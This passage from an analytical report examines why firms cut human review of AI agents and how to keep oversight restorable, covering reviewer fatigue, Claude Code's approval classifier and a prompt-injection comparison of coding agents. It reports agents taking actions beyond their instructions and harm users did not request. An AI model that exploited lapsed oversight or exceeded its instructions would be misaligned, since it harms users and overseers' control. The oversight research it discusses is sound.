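Customer service also has a warning sign of understaffing that human review of AI agents often lacks. When Commonwealth Bank had too few people, calls built up and team leaders had to answer them. When a firm lets its AI agents proceed without review, no such backlog forms.

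Ford provides the clearest example of restored human checking. Its veteran engineers, whom the company calls "internal auditors", run mandatory weekly design reviews to find likely failures before a design reaches the factory, and they reprogram AI tools that perform badly. Ford also now takes engines apart for inspection daily instead of about once every three months, according to *Ford Is Tearing Down Engines Every Day*, an article on the car website Guessing Headlights. These measures raise the share of work that people check and the skill of those who check it. It is unclear from Ford's account whether a veteran can block a design or only object to it.

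Amazon and Anthropic, which both use AI agents, also tightened control, Amazon through its sign-off rule and Anthropic by suspending web access in its tests. Both still had the engineers they needed, so neither had to rebuild a team.

National Australia Bank may become a harder case. In October 2026 it announced 1,500 job cuts, then delayed them until late January. Ed Husic, who chairs the parliamentary committee on banking, accused the bank of gutting its technology, risk and compliance divisions. The work of those divisions is closer to reviewing than call-centre work is. If the bank makes the cuts and later wants those staff back, the result will be better evidence on restoring oversight than the 45 jobs at Commonwealth Bank.

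### Factories that put people back

Manufacturers were reversing automation before generative AI. Tesla began producing its Model 3 on a highly automated line in 2017 and struggled to reach its targets. In April 2018 its chief executive, Elon Musk, said excessive automation had been a mistake, and the company removed a complicated network of conveyor belts. Tesla changed course within a year, while it still employed thousands of people who knew how to build cars.

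By 2014, after decades of automation, Toyota had set up about 100 workspaces in its Japanese plants where people made parts by hand, including crankshafts that machines normally forge. Managers wanted workers to understand the processes well enough to improve the machines. The company put Mitsuru Kawai, who had worked there for about fifty years, in charge of the effort. Toyota's example suggests that a firm can recover manual skills decades after automating if it still has someone who can teach them.

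These examples are more useful as evidence about skill than about oversight, because neither company was restoring the power to stop an automated system. Toyota's workers had long been able to halt the assembly line when they saw a problem. The examples also come from companies that went on to succeed. A manufacturer that lost its last experienced workers and declined is less likely to appear in accounts of people replacing robots.

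### Early and late returns

Commonwealth Bank restored 45 jobs within weeks because the employees were still there. It had to apologise and give up the expected savings, but it did not need to recruit or train anyone. Klarna's service agents were also easy to replace after a year. The suppliers it used in 2024 employed over 650,000 people in total, so Klarna could probably have bought back the old capacity whenever it wanted.

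Such quick reversals can't show what happens after skills fade, which takes at least months in studies of people who rely on AI. They are consistent with a restoration cost that starts low, but they don't rule out a steep rise later.

Ford took three years to add 350 specialists, and money probably doesn't explain the delay. At an assumed $250,000 each, they would cost about $88 million a year, less than 2% of the $4.8 billion a year that recalls were costing Ford by mid-2024. The company first had to recognise what it had lost, then find people with decades of experience. Even now, it expects to pay more than $1 billion in warranty and material costs this year, partly because its older vehicles still have their original faults.

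IBM is trying to avoid a cost of this kind by continuing to hire juniors. According to Tom's Hardware (2026), the company's head of human resources, Nickle LaMoreaux, expects that recruiting experienced staff from outside later would cost more. IBM has not tested this forecast by going ten years without hiring juniors.

Later returns therefore look slower and more expensive than early ones, but the early and late cases also involve different types of job. Ford's engineers would have been harder to replace than call-centre staff even after a month. To isolate the effect of delay, researchers would have to compare firms that restored the same kind of review after different lengths of time. Few firms could yet serve as the late cases. Klarna's assistant, one of the first to take over work on this scale, is less than three years old, and a firm that began removing reviewers in 2025 has had little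 time to find out whether it can still replace them.

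## Telling competitive decline from decline driven by reliability

A firm that removed reviewers in 2025 may have done so to keep up with rivals, or because its agents no longer made enough mistakes to justify checking. Both cuts look the same from outside, but a firm responding to rivals has reason to restore review when those rivals slow down. If the firm cut review because its agents had improved, it has reason to restore it only if the agents get worse.

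### When review pays for itself

For a firm that counts only its own costs, checking a piece of agent work pays when

error rate × loss per error × catch rate > cost of the review.

Suppose an uncaught error costs a firm 100, a review costs 1, and reviewers catch 80% of errors. At an error rate of 2%, a review prevents an average loss of 1.6, which is more than it costs. At 1%, it prevents an average loss of only 0.8, so the firm does better without review. The break-even error rate is 1.25%.

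This rule doesn't depend on competition, so a firm with no competitors would stop reviewing at the same error rate. It would also resume reviewing if a new model or harder work pushed the error rate back above 1.25%, as long as restoring review cost little.

Competition can still change a firm's decision about review by making each review more expensive. Reviews cause delays, which cost the firm more when customers can go to a faster rival. If this raises the cost of a review from 1 to 2, the firm stops reviewing at an error rate of 2%, although its agents are no better than before. An outsider who knows only that the firm has dropped review can't tell whether its errors fell or its delays became more expensive.

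Competition among AI developers can also make agents more reliable. If a firm then cuts review, the decline is still reliability-driven as defined here, because the firm would have cut review even if its rivals had kept theirs.

The rule assumes that reviewers never make good work worse. Suppose they wrongly change 1% of correct outputs, and each of these mistakes also costs 100. At an error rate of 2%, the benefit of a review falls from 1.6 to about 0.6, which is less than the review costs. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) cites a fact-checking experiment by Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky in which AI working alone did better than people and AI together. A firm whose AI does better alone could improve its results by dropping human review, whether or not it has rivals.

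A cut that follows this rule can still do harm, because the firm ignores other people's losses. If each error also costs outsiders 200 and the error rate is 1%, a review prevents an average loss of 2.4, of which only 0.8 would have fallen on the firm.

### Fading attention and the price of vigilance

Oversight can also decline when rivals and agents stay the same, because reviewers stop paying attention. Reid and colleagues describe how a growing volume of agent work wears reviewers down until they approve requests by reflex. Reflexive approval can go on for a long time before a failure reveals it.

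Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated a reviewer who catches every dangerous action in the first 25 reviews. With each further review, the chance of catching one falls by 2 percentage points, down to a minimum of 20%. When the reviewer checks all 125 actions in the simulation, 57% of the dangerous ones get through. When a filter passes on only the riskiest 64% of actions, 42% get through. Turan assumed this rate of tiring rather than measuring it in people, but the simulation illustrates how a firm might reduce the number of reviews to make them better.

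People also check less when they have less time or more confidence in the AI. Participants interviewed for *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) described doing this, and some of their accounts suggest that they didn't notice it at the time. One participant mentioned competition: "If we do not use AI tools, we will be behind". That is a reason to use AI, but it doesn't show that competition made the participant check it less.

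Even a reviewer who could stay alert may have little reason to. As an AI makes fewer errors, a firm has to pay more to get people to check it carefully, which the Wharton professors Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon call the human-AI contracting paradox. Yin, Su and Li (2026) prove a general version in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*.

In their model, the firm can observe whether the final output is correct but not the reviewer's effort. Suppose effort e ranges from 0 to 1, the reviewer catches an AI error with probability e, and effort costs the reviewer e²/2. The AI errs with probability p, and the firm pays R for each correct output. Extra effort earns the reviewer more only when the AI has made an error, so the reviewer chooses e = pR. To keep effort at 0.5, the firm has to pay R = 0.5/p.

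| AI error rate | Pay per correct output needed to keep effort at 0.5 |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5 |
| 1% | 50 |
| 0.1% | 500 |

The effort costs the reviewer only 0.125 per output. Most of the pay rewards outputs that would have been correct anyway. Yin and colleagues prove that with other ways of paying for accuracy alone, the necessary pay still grows without limit as errors become rarer. Their model rules out negative payments, so a firm that could impose heavy fines for missed errors might avoid the paradox.

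Yin and colleagues propose planting errors in the outputs that reviewers check. If 5% of outputs contain a planted error and the reviewer earns a bonus of 10 for catching one, the reviewer's effort stays at 0.5 however reliable the AI is. The bonuses cost the firm an average of 0.25 per output. The method works only if reviewers can't tell planted errors from real ones.

Under the contracting paradox, a firm may give up checks that are worth doing. In the earlier example, when the error rate is 2%, a review prevents a loss of 1.6 and takes work worth 1. If the firm has to pay 2 to ensure the reviewer does the work, it is better off without the review. Knowledge at Wharton adds that some firms may instead delay adopting advanced AI, or prefer a less reliable system because it keeps people engaged.

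Dell'Acqua's field experiment, *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, offers some evidence that more reliable AI can reduce human oversight. In it, 181 professional recruiters reviewed nearly 8,000 résumés. According to the D3 Institute at Harvard, those given lower-quality AI were less likely to select its recommended candidate automatically. Rivalry between firms can't explain this result, because the comparison was between recruiters given different AI.

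### What each cause predicts

These causes should leave different traces in data on how firms and users review agents' work.

| Cause of the decline | After a rival's release | After a drop in model quality | As users gain experience | In firms without rivals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rivalry | Review falls | Review recovers only if the extra errors cost more than the lost business | No particular change | No decline |
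| More reliable agents | No change, unless the firm adopts the new agent | Review recovers | Review falls until users know how reliable the agent is | The same decline |
| Fading attention | No change | Little change until someone notices the errors | Review keeps getting weaker | The same decline |
| Costlier vigilance | No change | Effort recovers, because there are more errors to find | No change if the error rate stays the same | The same decline |

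If review declined because agents were reliable, it should recover when they become less reliable, but a high cost of restoring it can prevent this. A firm that dismissed its reviewers because its agents rarely erred may be unable to replace them when the agents get worse. Recovery after a drop in quality is good evidence that reliability drove the decline, but competition is only one possible reason for a lack of recovery.

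More reliable agents and more expensive careful review have similar observable effects, but a firm can tell them apart by changing how it pays reviewers. A bonus for catching planted errors should improve review if reviewers lack motivation, but it won't make review worthwhile if real errors have become too rare to justify the cost.

Scrutiny can decline without competition. The US patent office has no rival in granting US patents, yet the examiners described earlier scrutinised applications less when they had less time. Rivalry could still contribute to declines elsewhere.

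### How Claude Code users change with experience

The most detailed public data on these predictions come from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Anthropic reported in February 2026 that users with 750 sessions choose full automatic approval about twice as often as new users. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in 9% of its turns (stretches of work from start to stop) compared with 5% for new users.

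Growing trust or fading attention could explain a gradual rise in automatic approval as users gain experience. Competition explains this less well, since it should affect new and experienced users alike. But the heaviest users may have wanted fewer prompts from the start. The approval data cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by February had averaged about five a day or more. Claude Code also started everyone on manual approval, so part of the rise may come from users finding the setting they preferred.

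Anthropic interprets the interruptions as a sign that experienced users watch the agent and step in when necessary. This probably overstates how much checking has replaced the prompts. Anthropic had Claude classify the reasons for 500,000 interruptions. In 32% of them, the user was providing missing technical context or corrections. In another 17%, Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7%, the user already had enough help to continue alone.

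The rate per turn also depends on how long turns last. If experienced users' turns lasted twice as long as new users' turns, interrupting 9% of them would mean slightly fewer interruptions per minute than new users make by interrupting 5% of theirs. The Decoder drew the less reassuring conclusion from the same data that experienced users give the AI more freedom without intervening much more often.

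Human interventions inside Anthropic fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session, but this does not necessarily mean that staff were checking less. Interventions would also fall by 39% if the agent made 39% fewer errors and staff kept catching the same share of them.

Anthropic also found that the longest 0.1% of turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026. The increase was smooth across model releases, and Anthropic argues that better models alone would have produced sudden jumps. The same reasoning counts against rivalry as the cause, since rivals also release products on particular days, which would produce jumps too. Gradual learning by users and small product improvements fit the data better. However, the longest turns are a poor guide to ordinary use, because the median turn stayed at around 45 seconds.

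Among customers who build their own agents on Anthropic's models, people were involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex ones. This is hard to reconcile with the review-pays rule, because firms should review complex tasks more if errors on them are more frequent or more harmful. Anthropic suggests that approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows. If so, the cost of review rises faster than its benefit, and firms following the rule would review less even though the agent is no more reliable.

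### When a classifier replaces the prompts

Anthropic reported in August 2026 that users approved 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, compared with 93% in an earlier Anthropic post, though the two figures may cover different periods and users. Approval rates that high suggest that many people had stopped reading the prompts, but users still rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented. They seem to have kept their attention for decisions about what the agent should do.

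Many users had already turned off some or all permission prompts themselves. Anthropic found that 62% had at some point bypassed all permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks bypassed.

In Anthropic's experiment with planted dangerous commands, testers blocked far fewer of the commands after 50 or more prompts than early in a session. This is the clearest evidence of fading attention, and neither better agents nor new rivals can explain a drop within a single session. Part of the drop may come from differences between testers, however, since those who clicked quickly may have been more likely to reach 50 prompts.

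The automated classifier alone stopped 937 of the 1,053 commands. The testers blocked only six that it let through, so using both would have stopped 943.

Under the review-pays rule, the case for such prompts had become weak. With a loss of 100 and a review cost of 1, a reviewer who catches 13.6% of dangerous commands, as the testers did, is worthwhile only if more than 7% of all commands are dangerous. The testers caught 6 of the 116 dangerous commands that the classifier missed. At that rate, adding human review after the classifier is worthwhile only if more than 19% of the commands it lets through are dangerous.

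A firm with no competitors could therefore have good reason to replace its prompts with the classifier, which would catch more and cost less. This would not be a reliability-driven decline in the strict sense, because the agent need not have become any safer.

Anthropic made auto mode the default in August, and whether that improved oversight depends on what each user did before. People who had switched off all prompts gained a check, and people who approved everything by reflex probably gained a better one. For someone who had reviewed every action carefully, the earlier post calls the change "arguably a regression", because the classifier missed 17% of 52 real actions that overstepped Claude's instructions. Anthropic still recommends personal review of high-stakes changes to production systems.

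Human oversight as defined here shrank for everyone who had been reading the prompts, even if their protection improved. Some of that oversight may have moved to a later stage. At Adobe and Nuro, two companies that use auto mode, engineers receive finished pull requests for review. They can reject the code, but any harmful action the agent took while writing it has already happened.

The evidence that auto mode protects the average user better is fairly strong, because the difference in the test was large. But Anthropic sells the product, designed the comparison and reported a productivity gain alongside it. The evidence from real use is weaker. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode contained serious harm the user hadn't explicitly asked for. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing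 different work. The figures also don't give the rate of harm across all sessions.

Anthropic also commissioned a test comparing its product with OpenAI's, in which attackers hid malicious instructions in material that the agents read. No attack succeeded against Anthropic's newest models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol with the automatic review in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Most of this gap came from the models. With permission checks off, the success rates were 0.09% for Anthropic's models and 19.03% for OpenAI's. OpenAI had released a newer version of its automatic review by the time Anthropic published the results.

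The comparison shows that the two companies compete over automated checks, but not that competition led them to replace human approval. OpenAI had released its version in April, as *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes. Each company may have been responding to the other, or each may have discovered separately that users tire of prompts and that models had become good enough to check agents' actions. Even a monopolist would have reason to make the switch, since customers get more from an agent that can work for hours without interruption.

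The UK AI Security Institute found in its tests for *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that let monitors catch an AI system's misbehaviour are weakening, so automated checks may become less dependable.

### A survey of IT leaders

Claude Code's data describe users of one product. A wider survey by JumpCloud, which sells software for controlling what employees and AI agents can access, covered 800 IT leaders in the United States and Britain at organisations with 200 to 2,500 employees. JumpCloud's *AI Agents Are Entering Critical Workflows. Who's Governing Them?* compares their answers with those from a survey about six months earlier.

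| Policy on high-risk AI actions | Earlier survey | 2026 survey |
|---|---|---|
| Human review before the action | 40% | 25% |
| Full autonomy without human review | 11% | 26% |

Another 44% of organisations in the newer survey relied on automated review after the action.

With 800 respondents, chance alone is unlikely to produce a fall of 15 percentage points, but differences between the surveys are a more serious problem. JumpCloud warns that the trends are only directional, because the question wording, answer options and mix of respondents changed. The newer survey included only organisations that use Google Workspace as their main office software. Some respondents could also have chosen a new answer option instead of "human review" even though nothing had changed at their firms.

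The interval may also have been longer than six months. JumpCloud's *The Dual Disconnect* (2026), which contains some of the earlier results that the newer report uses for comparison, drew on a September 2025 survey of 825 IT leaders. If the earlier oversight figures came from that survey, up to ten months may have passed before JumpCloud published the new ones in July 2026.

JumpCloud's *New Study* (2026), the press release for the newer survey, overstates the results in its headline, which says most organisations have abandoned human oversight of AI. Only 26% reported full autonomy, and people may still look at what automated reviews flag. The release also promotes JumpCloud's product for governing agents, so the company benefits if readers find the results alarming.

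The survey provides little evidence about why firms cut review. The share of firms that called themselves mature in deploying AI fell from 40% to 23%, and three-quarters said AI was advancing faster than their ability to manage its risks. Firms that cut review because they trusted their agents more might also have felt better prepared, so these answers count somewhat against growing reliability as the whole explanation. However, a firm can doubt its own preparation and still trust its agents.

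Competition could explain why firms give agents more freedom despite these doubts, but so could tight budgets. Only 42% of IT leaders said their budgets had grown, though 91% had expected them to, and 44% of organisations were giving more priority to cutting costs. JumpCloud's report doesn't compare firms facing strong competition with firms facing little.

### Research that could isolate rivalry

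No published study appears to have isolated the effect of competition on firms' human oversight of AI agents. The laboratory race described earlier comes closest, but its experimenters set the level of risk rather than the rival's moves, and its players had no reviewers. Several designs could provide better evidence.

Researchers could measure how much agent work firms review in the weeks before and after a rival releases a faster product. The main difficulty is that a new AI model gives every firm access to a better agent at the same time. It would help to study firms that can't adopt the new agent when their rivals can, perhaps because of a contract with another developer. If those firms cut review, their own agents' reliability can't be the reason.

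Events in April 2026 show how easily the timing of a decline in oversight can obscure its cause. Claude Code's users had complained for two months about falling quality. Willison (2026), in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, relayed Anthropic's finding that three faults in the software around the models were responsible. Anthropic published its explanation within days of OpenAI's release of automatic review in Codex. If Claude Code users had started checking the agent's work less that month, they might have been responding either to rivals who used Codex or to an agent that was working properly again.

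One way to separate the two causes is to compare firms that have close rivals with similar firms that have none. If the firms with rivals cut human review from 80% of their agents' work to 50% over a year, and the others cut it from 80% to 60%, then shared causes such as reliability and fading attention would account for 20 points of the drop, and rivalry for the other 10. But a regional water company and a software firm differ in other ways besides how much competition they face. A better comparison would follow the same kind of firm in several regions, with a new competitor entering only some of them.

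A law might require human review only in firms above a certain size, or a regulator might impose it on one company after an accident. Researchers could then check whether rivals not covered by the rule also keep more of their human review. This test matches the definition of competitive decline most closely, because it shows what a firm does when its rivals keep their oversight.

The result could go either way. In the example of firms A and B, B gains 2 per round by cutting review if A has cut too, but 3 if A keeps full review. A rule that requires only A to keep full review would therefore increase B's incentive to cut, and A could no longer threaten to retaliate by cutting too. If B then cut review to take customers from A, competition would be the motive, but the cut wouldn't count as competitive decline as defined here, because A had kept its oversight. A comparison with monopolies would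 detect this kind of cut, so researchers need both designs.

Anthropic's rollout of auto mode allows a similar test without a law. Auto mode became the default for Team plans in August, while customers on Enterprise plans and cloud platforms still had to choose it themselves. Researchers could test whether Enterprise customers whose rivals were mostly on Team plans switched sooner than other Enterprise customers. Anthropic has the usage data, but someone would have to work out which customers compete with each other. The two groups would also need to be alike in other ways, since a firm with many small rivals may differ from one with a few large ones.

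One of the faults behind the spring complaints could help researchers measure how reliability affects oversight. From 26 March, Claude Code kept discarding its earlier reasoning in sessions that had been idle for more than an hour, which made it forgetful. Researchers could compare sessions idle for slightly more than an hour with sessions idle for slightly less. Competition was the same for both groups, and their users were probably similar, but one group had a worse agent. If users with the worse agent interrupted it more often or turned off automatic approval, reliability would have affected their oversight. If they didn't, they may have failed to notice the fault, which is plausible because, according to InfoQ (2026), Anthropic's own tests and internal use had missed all three faults.

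In all of these designs, researchers would have to measure both how often people check and how well. A firm that kept every approval prompt after a rival's release would appear unchanged, even if its staff had begun to approve everything. Researchers could detect this change by planting a few harmless test errors before and after the release and comparing how many the staff caught.

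## Measures that keep oversight restorable

A firm may never learn whether it cut review because of its rivals or because its agents improved, but it can still keep the cut easy to undo. The cost of restoring review, F in the earlier examples, has several parts, and a measure that lowers one may not lower the others. For example, a working approval prompt is of little use if the firm's staff can no longer judge what it shows them.

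### Practice without the AI

Singh and colleagues list several ways institutions keep people in practice. Some ban AI from some work, and some make people handle a minimum number of cases before giving them access to it. Others have workers commit to a judgement before they consult the AI. Shell, for example, requires early-career employees to frame a problem before using AI. A code reviewer could similarly note what might go wrong with a change before reading the agent's explanation. Frigerio and colleagues cite experiments in which people learned more when AI gave them explanations but left the decision to them. The AI's recommendations improved decisions at the time without a comparable gain in learning.

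Aviation has dealt with this problem for much longer, because airline pilots usually fly by hand only during takeoff and landing. The FAA's *Flightpath Management* (2022) advises airlines to encourage manual flying on ordinary flights, sometimes for a whole departure or arrival, when weather, traffic and workload allow. It warns against quotas, such as ten hours a month, unless scientific evidence supports them. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is more cautious and wants airlines to assess carefully when pilots may practise on commercial flights. According to EASA's *Manual Flight Training and Operations* (2025), some European airlines require full automation except at takeoff and landing, while others encourage pilots to switch it off whenever possible below a certain altitude.

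Neither text is binding, which people who cite aviation as a model sometimes overlook. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* argues that employers should require practice without AI, just as pilots "must regularly fly without autopilot". US rules require pilots to fly certain manoeuvres by hand in training, but only recommend the practice on ordinary flights. In *Flight rules for clinical AI*, Ong, Merle and colleagues (2026), a group that includes Lufthansa flight safety staff, suggest setting quotas of cases that doctors handle without AI, and withdrawing the AI without warning to see whether doctors can cope. The FAA advises against quotas of this kind unless there is evidence to support them.

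Studies of pilots suggest that thinking skills need more practice than physical ones. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator for *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*. The pilots could still scan their instruments and control the aircraft reasonably well, even if they rarely practised. They had more trouble recognising failed instruments and keeping track of their position without a map display. Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was flying also did worse on these tasks. Reviewing an AI agent's work is more like these tasks than like controlling the aircraft.

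Physical skills can fade too. *Flying the Needles* (2016) tested 126 pilots on a manual approach and found that long-haul crews, who make few flights a month, flew less precisely than short-haul crews. Recent practice predicted performance better than total experience did. Pilots may not notice the loss. The Flight Safety Foundation describes a study in which 30 airline pilots believed they were still highly skilled, but flew all five test manoeuvres below the standard for a US airline pilot's certificate. A firm therefore needs to test its reviewers instead of asking them whether they are still competent.

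Enough practice may also prevent lasting dependence on AI. In Frigerio and colleagues' model, high and low AI use can both be stable because losing skill makes AI more attractive. People who keep practising while they use AI lose less skill, which weakens this feedback. Above a critical level of retained skill, only one stable state remains for any given benefit of AI. People may still use AI heavily while it is useful, but a temporary rise in its benefit no longer leaves them dependent once it ends.

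The necessary practice could take a lot of time. In the case described earlier, the critical level was 47% of full skill. People in the model learn and forget at the same speed, so a person who alternates quickly between aided and unaided work would have to work unaided about 47% of the time to stay at that level. The pilot studies suggest that some well-learned skills need much less practice, but they don't show how much a code reviewer would need.

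When staff practise, the firm bears the loss first, through slower or worse work. Singh and colleagues summarise the economist Gary Becker's classic account, in which workers ultimately pay for training in skills that any employer would value, because they accept lower wages while they train. Firms have more reason to pay for skills that are useful only to them. A software firm might therefore fund practice on its own codebase but expect engineers to maintain their general debugging skills themselves. Under competition, firms can easily postpone practice because missing one session has no visible effect.

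Practice can also become a formality. Halldale's *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis* (2025) is a trade-press account of a survey of just over 20 airlines. Respondents said pilots avoid flying by hand because monitoring systems might flag their deviations. Less experienced pilots practised least. Reviewers whose scores affect their pay may similarly choose easy cases when they work unaided. The FAA warns that familiar exercises may not measure pilots' underlying skill and recommends including unexpected ones.

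### Staged removal and reserve reviewers

A firm can test whether it still needs reviewers before it dismisses them. If its agents produce 400 changes a week, it could stop reviewing a random half for six months, which would leave about 5,200 changes in each group. If serious faults got through in 1% of the unreviewed changes and 0.5% of the reviewed ones, the firm would expect 52 unreviewed changes with faults and 26 reviewed ones, a difference that chance is unlikely to explain. During the trial, the firm would forgo half of what it could have saved by ending all review.

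A firm that expects a rival to take its business may decide it can't wait six months. Even if it starts the trial, managers may move to the next stage on the planned date regardless of the results. The firm can make this harder by writing down in advance which results would stop the removal of oversight.

After removing routine review, a firm can keep some reviewers in reserve. This is worth the price if

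yearly cost of the reserve < yearly chance of needing full review again × amount the reserve would then save.

For example, suppose a reserve costs 40 a year. Without it, restoring full review costs 300 and takes a year, during which uncaught errors cost another 200. With it, restoring review costs 100 and takes three months, and the errors cost 50. The reserve saves 350 when review has to be restored, so it is worth keeping if the yearly chance of needing it is above about 11%. The interest rate doesn't affect this threshold, because the firm pays for the reserve only until it needs it.

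If AI has become reliable, much of this money is wasted. At a 2% chance of needing full review again, the reserve is worth only 7 a year, and the firm would do better to spend the other 33 on something else. But the firm can't estimate that chance from an agent's past error rate alone, because a new model, harder tasks or a deliberate attack could also make review necessary again.

The firm's own calculation leaves out harm to others. If a faster return to full review would also spare outsiders a loss of 300, the reserve is worthwhile for society once the yearly chance reaches about 6%. Between 6% and 11%, a firm will keep a reserve only if a regulator or customer requires it or pays for it.

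Competition can lead a firm to cut even a profitable reserve. At a 15% chance of needing it each year, the reserve above is worth its cost, but there is a 44% chance that the firm won't use it in the first five years, while a rival without one saves 40 a year. The reserve may also become unusable if its members move to other work and stop reviewing. Regular reviewing would keep them in practice, and an occasional week of full review would show how quickly the firm could restore full review.

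A reserve at one firm may not be enough to end a joint lapse, because a rival without one may still prefer not to restore its own review. If so, the first firm has less reason to pay for one.

### Expiring permissions and dormant approval points

When a firm lets an agent act without approval, it can set an end date for the permission. The approval requirement then returns automatically unless someone renews the permission. A firm that grants four such permissions a month has 96 after two years if they never expire. If they expire every six months and managers renew half of them each time, it has 45.

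This works only if managers think about each renewal. If they renew 97% of permissions, the rate at which Claude Code users approve permission prompts, the firm still has 92 of them after two years. Managers will take more care if each renewal requires recent evidence from the agent's work and the signature of someone who doesn't benefit from the permission.

Expiring permissions are a small burden, so a firm under competition could keep them. Competitive pressure is more likely to make the firm lengthen the terms or renew permissions in bulk, especially after an expired permission has delayed urgent work. Expiry restores only the requirement for approval, so the firm still needs someone who can judge the action.

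A firm can also leave approval points in its software when it switches them off, so that it can restore them without redesigning the system. Passi and Singh recommend deliberate points of friction where people can inspect, redirect or stop an agent. They add that a pause button doesn't help someone who can't tell what the agent has done, so the firm also needs to keep the logs and displays that reviewers would use.

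Developers pay to maintain these approval points, which may stop working if nobody uses them. Even if the approval button works, the approved action may fail, as half did after a pause in Deng and colleagues' tests of CrewAI. Switching the approval points on for one day a month would reveal such faults and show whether business partners' systems allow enough time for a person to answer. A firm in a hurry will probably keep the unused code but drop the monthly test, because only the test delays work.

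### Baselines, near misses and planted errors

A fixed written baseline stops a firm from treating each cut in review as normal. It works best when it specifies a result, such as catching 80% of planted errors, because the firm can then reduce hours if better tools make reviewers faster. Although the baseline costs almost nothing to write, it may be expensive to meet, so a firm under pressure may lower it. If the firm has to record its evidence for every change, later managers can see whether the agents improved or the firm just lowered its standard.

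Logs of near misses help managers judge whether the baseline is still right. Reporting takes staff time, and a firm that publishes its log may look less safe than a rival that records nothing. The log is also of little use if people fear blame and report only trivial errors. Confidential reporting, as in aviation, reduces that fear.

Planted errors are the most direct test of whether reviewers still notice problems. Many airports insert images of fictional weapons into X-rays of 1% to 4% of passengers' bags. The screener learns immediately whether the threat was fictional and, if it was, checks the bag again without the inserted image. A software firm would likewise have to remove every planted fault before deploying the code.

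Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed about 1.2 million of these tests, taken by 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. Screeners' scores predicted how well they caught real prohibited items that testers tried to smuggle through. About 100 images per screener gave a reasonably consistent score, provided the images were hard enough. By the study's formula, it would take about 170 images to reach the higher consistency recommended for decisions about individuals, such as sending someone for retraining.

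Few firms could test individual reviewers that thoroughly. A reviewer who checks 100 changes a week, three of them with planted errors, would need 33 weeks to be tested on 100 errors. A team of four would reach 100 in about eight weeks, enough to estimate the team's catch rate to within about 10 percentage points. Small firms may therefore do better to test teams than rank individuals.

Experiments in other fields suggest that reviewers may miss many errors from the start:

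- *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites a study by Biro and colleagues (2025), in which doctors caught only about a quarter to a third of the errors planted in patient messages drafted by AI.
- In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checking an AI's ratings of teaching videos caught 44% of planted errors and wrongly challenged 10% of correct ratings. They caught 29% of the smallest errors and 55% of the largest, so a firm that plants only obvious errors will overestimate its reviewers.

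The test loses its value when people learn to recognise it. Screeners surveyed for *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022) judged 34% of the images unrealistic, for instance because a gun lay on top of a small purse. The share was 65% for images projected onto loose items in a tray and 8% for those projected onto bags. The study concluded that the tests still served their purpose but that their flaws should be reduced.

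Airports can't always save money by dropping these tests, because many countries require them and EU rules require extra training for screeners who score too low. A software firm usually has no such obligation, but it is more likely to keep the tests if a large customer makes the results a condition of the contract.

### Rules that tighten oversight for everyone

Firms A and B can both be stuck at low review because each would rather let the other restore full review alone. They could prevent this by agreeing in advance that if an agent at either firm causes more than a set amount of damage, both will return to full review by a fixed date. Each firm would leave a deposit with an outside body and lose the money if it missed the date. The table shows what each choice is worth to a firm when restoring review costs 7 and the discount factor is 0.8.

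| Deposit | Both restore | Wait while the rival restores | Restore alone | Both stay low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 43 | 45 | 31 | 40 |
| 3 | 43 | 42 | 31 | 37 |
| 10 | 43 | 35 | 31 | 30 |

With a deposit of 3, a firm does better by restoring review if it expects its rival to do the same, and the shared date gives it a reason to expect that. A deposit of 10 makes restoring review the better choice whatever the rival does.

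Each firm bears the burden of restoring its own oversight, but the rule gives neither an advantage. Firms may find it easier to agree to the rule before a lapse, when neither knows which will have the accident. After an accident, a firm might ask for a delay or dispute the cause, as Amazon did after its outages. A rule based on the amount of damage leaves less room for argument than one based on fault. Firms would still have an incentive to hide accidents, and triggering the rule with near-miss reports would discourage reporting.

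The rule would also achieve little if a firm could satisfy it just by switching prompts back on. Before returning the deposit, the outside body would have to test whether reviewers catch errors. Agreements between rivals can raise antitrust problems, so a regulator, insurer or major customer might be better placed to impose the rule. The White House Accord already gives six companies common deadlines, but these are set by the calendar rather than triggered by an accident.

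A rule that covers every firm can also force some to pay for review they don't need, because their agents differ from the one that caused the accident. Limiting the rule to firms that use that agent for similar tasks would reduce this waste, but rivals using other agents could then continue with less review and take customers from the firms that had to restore it.
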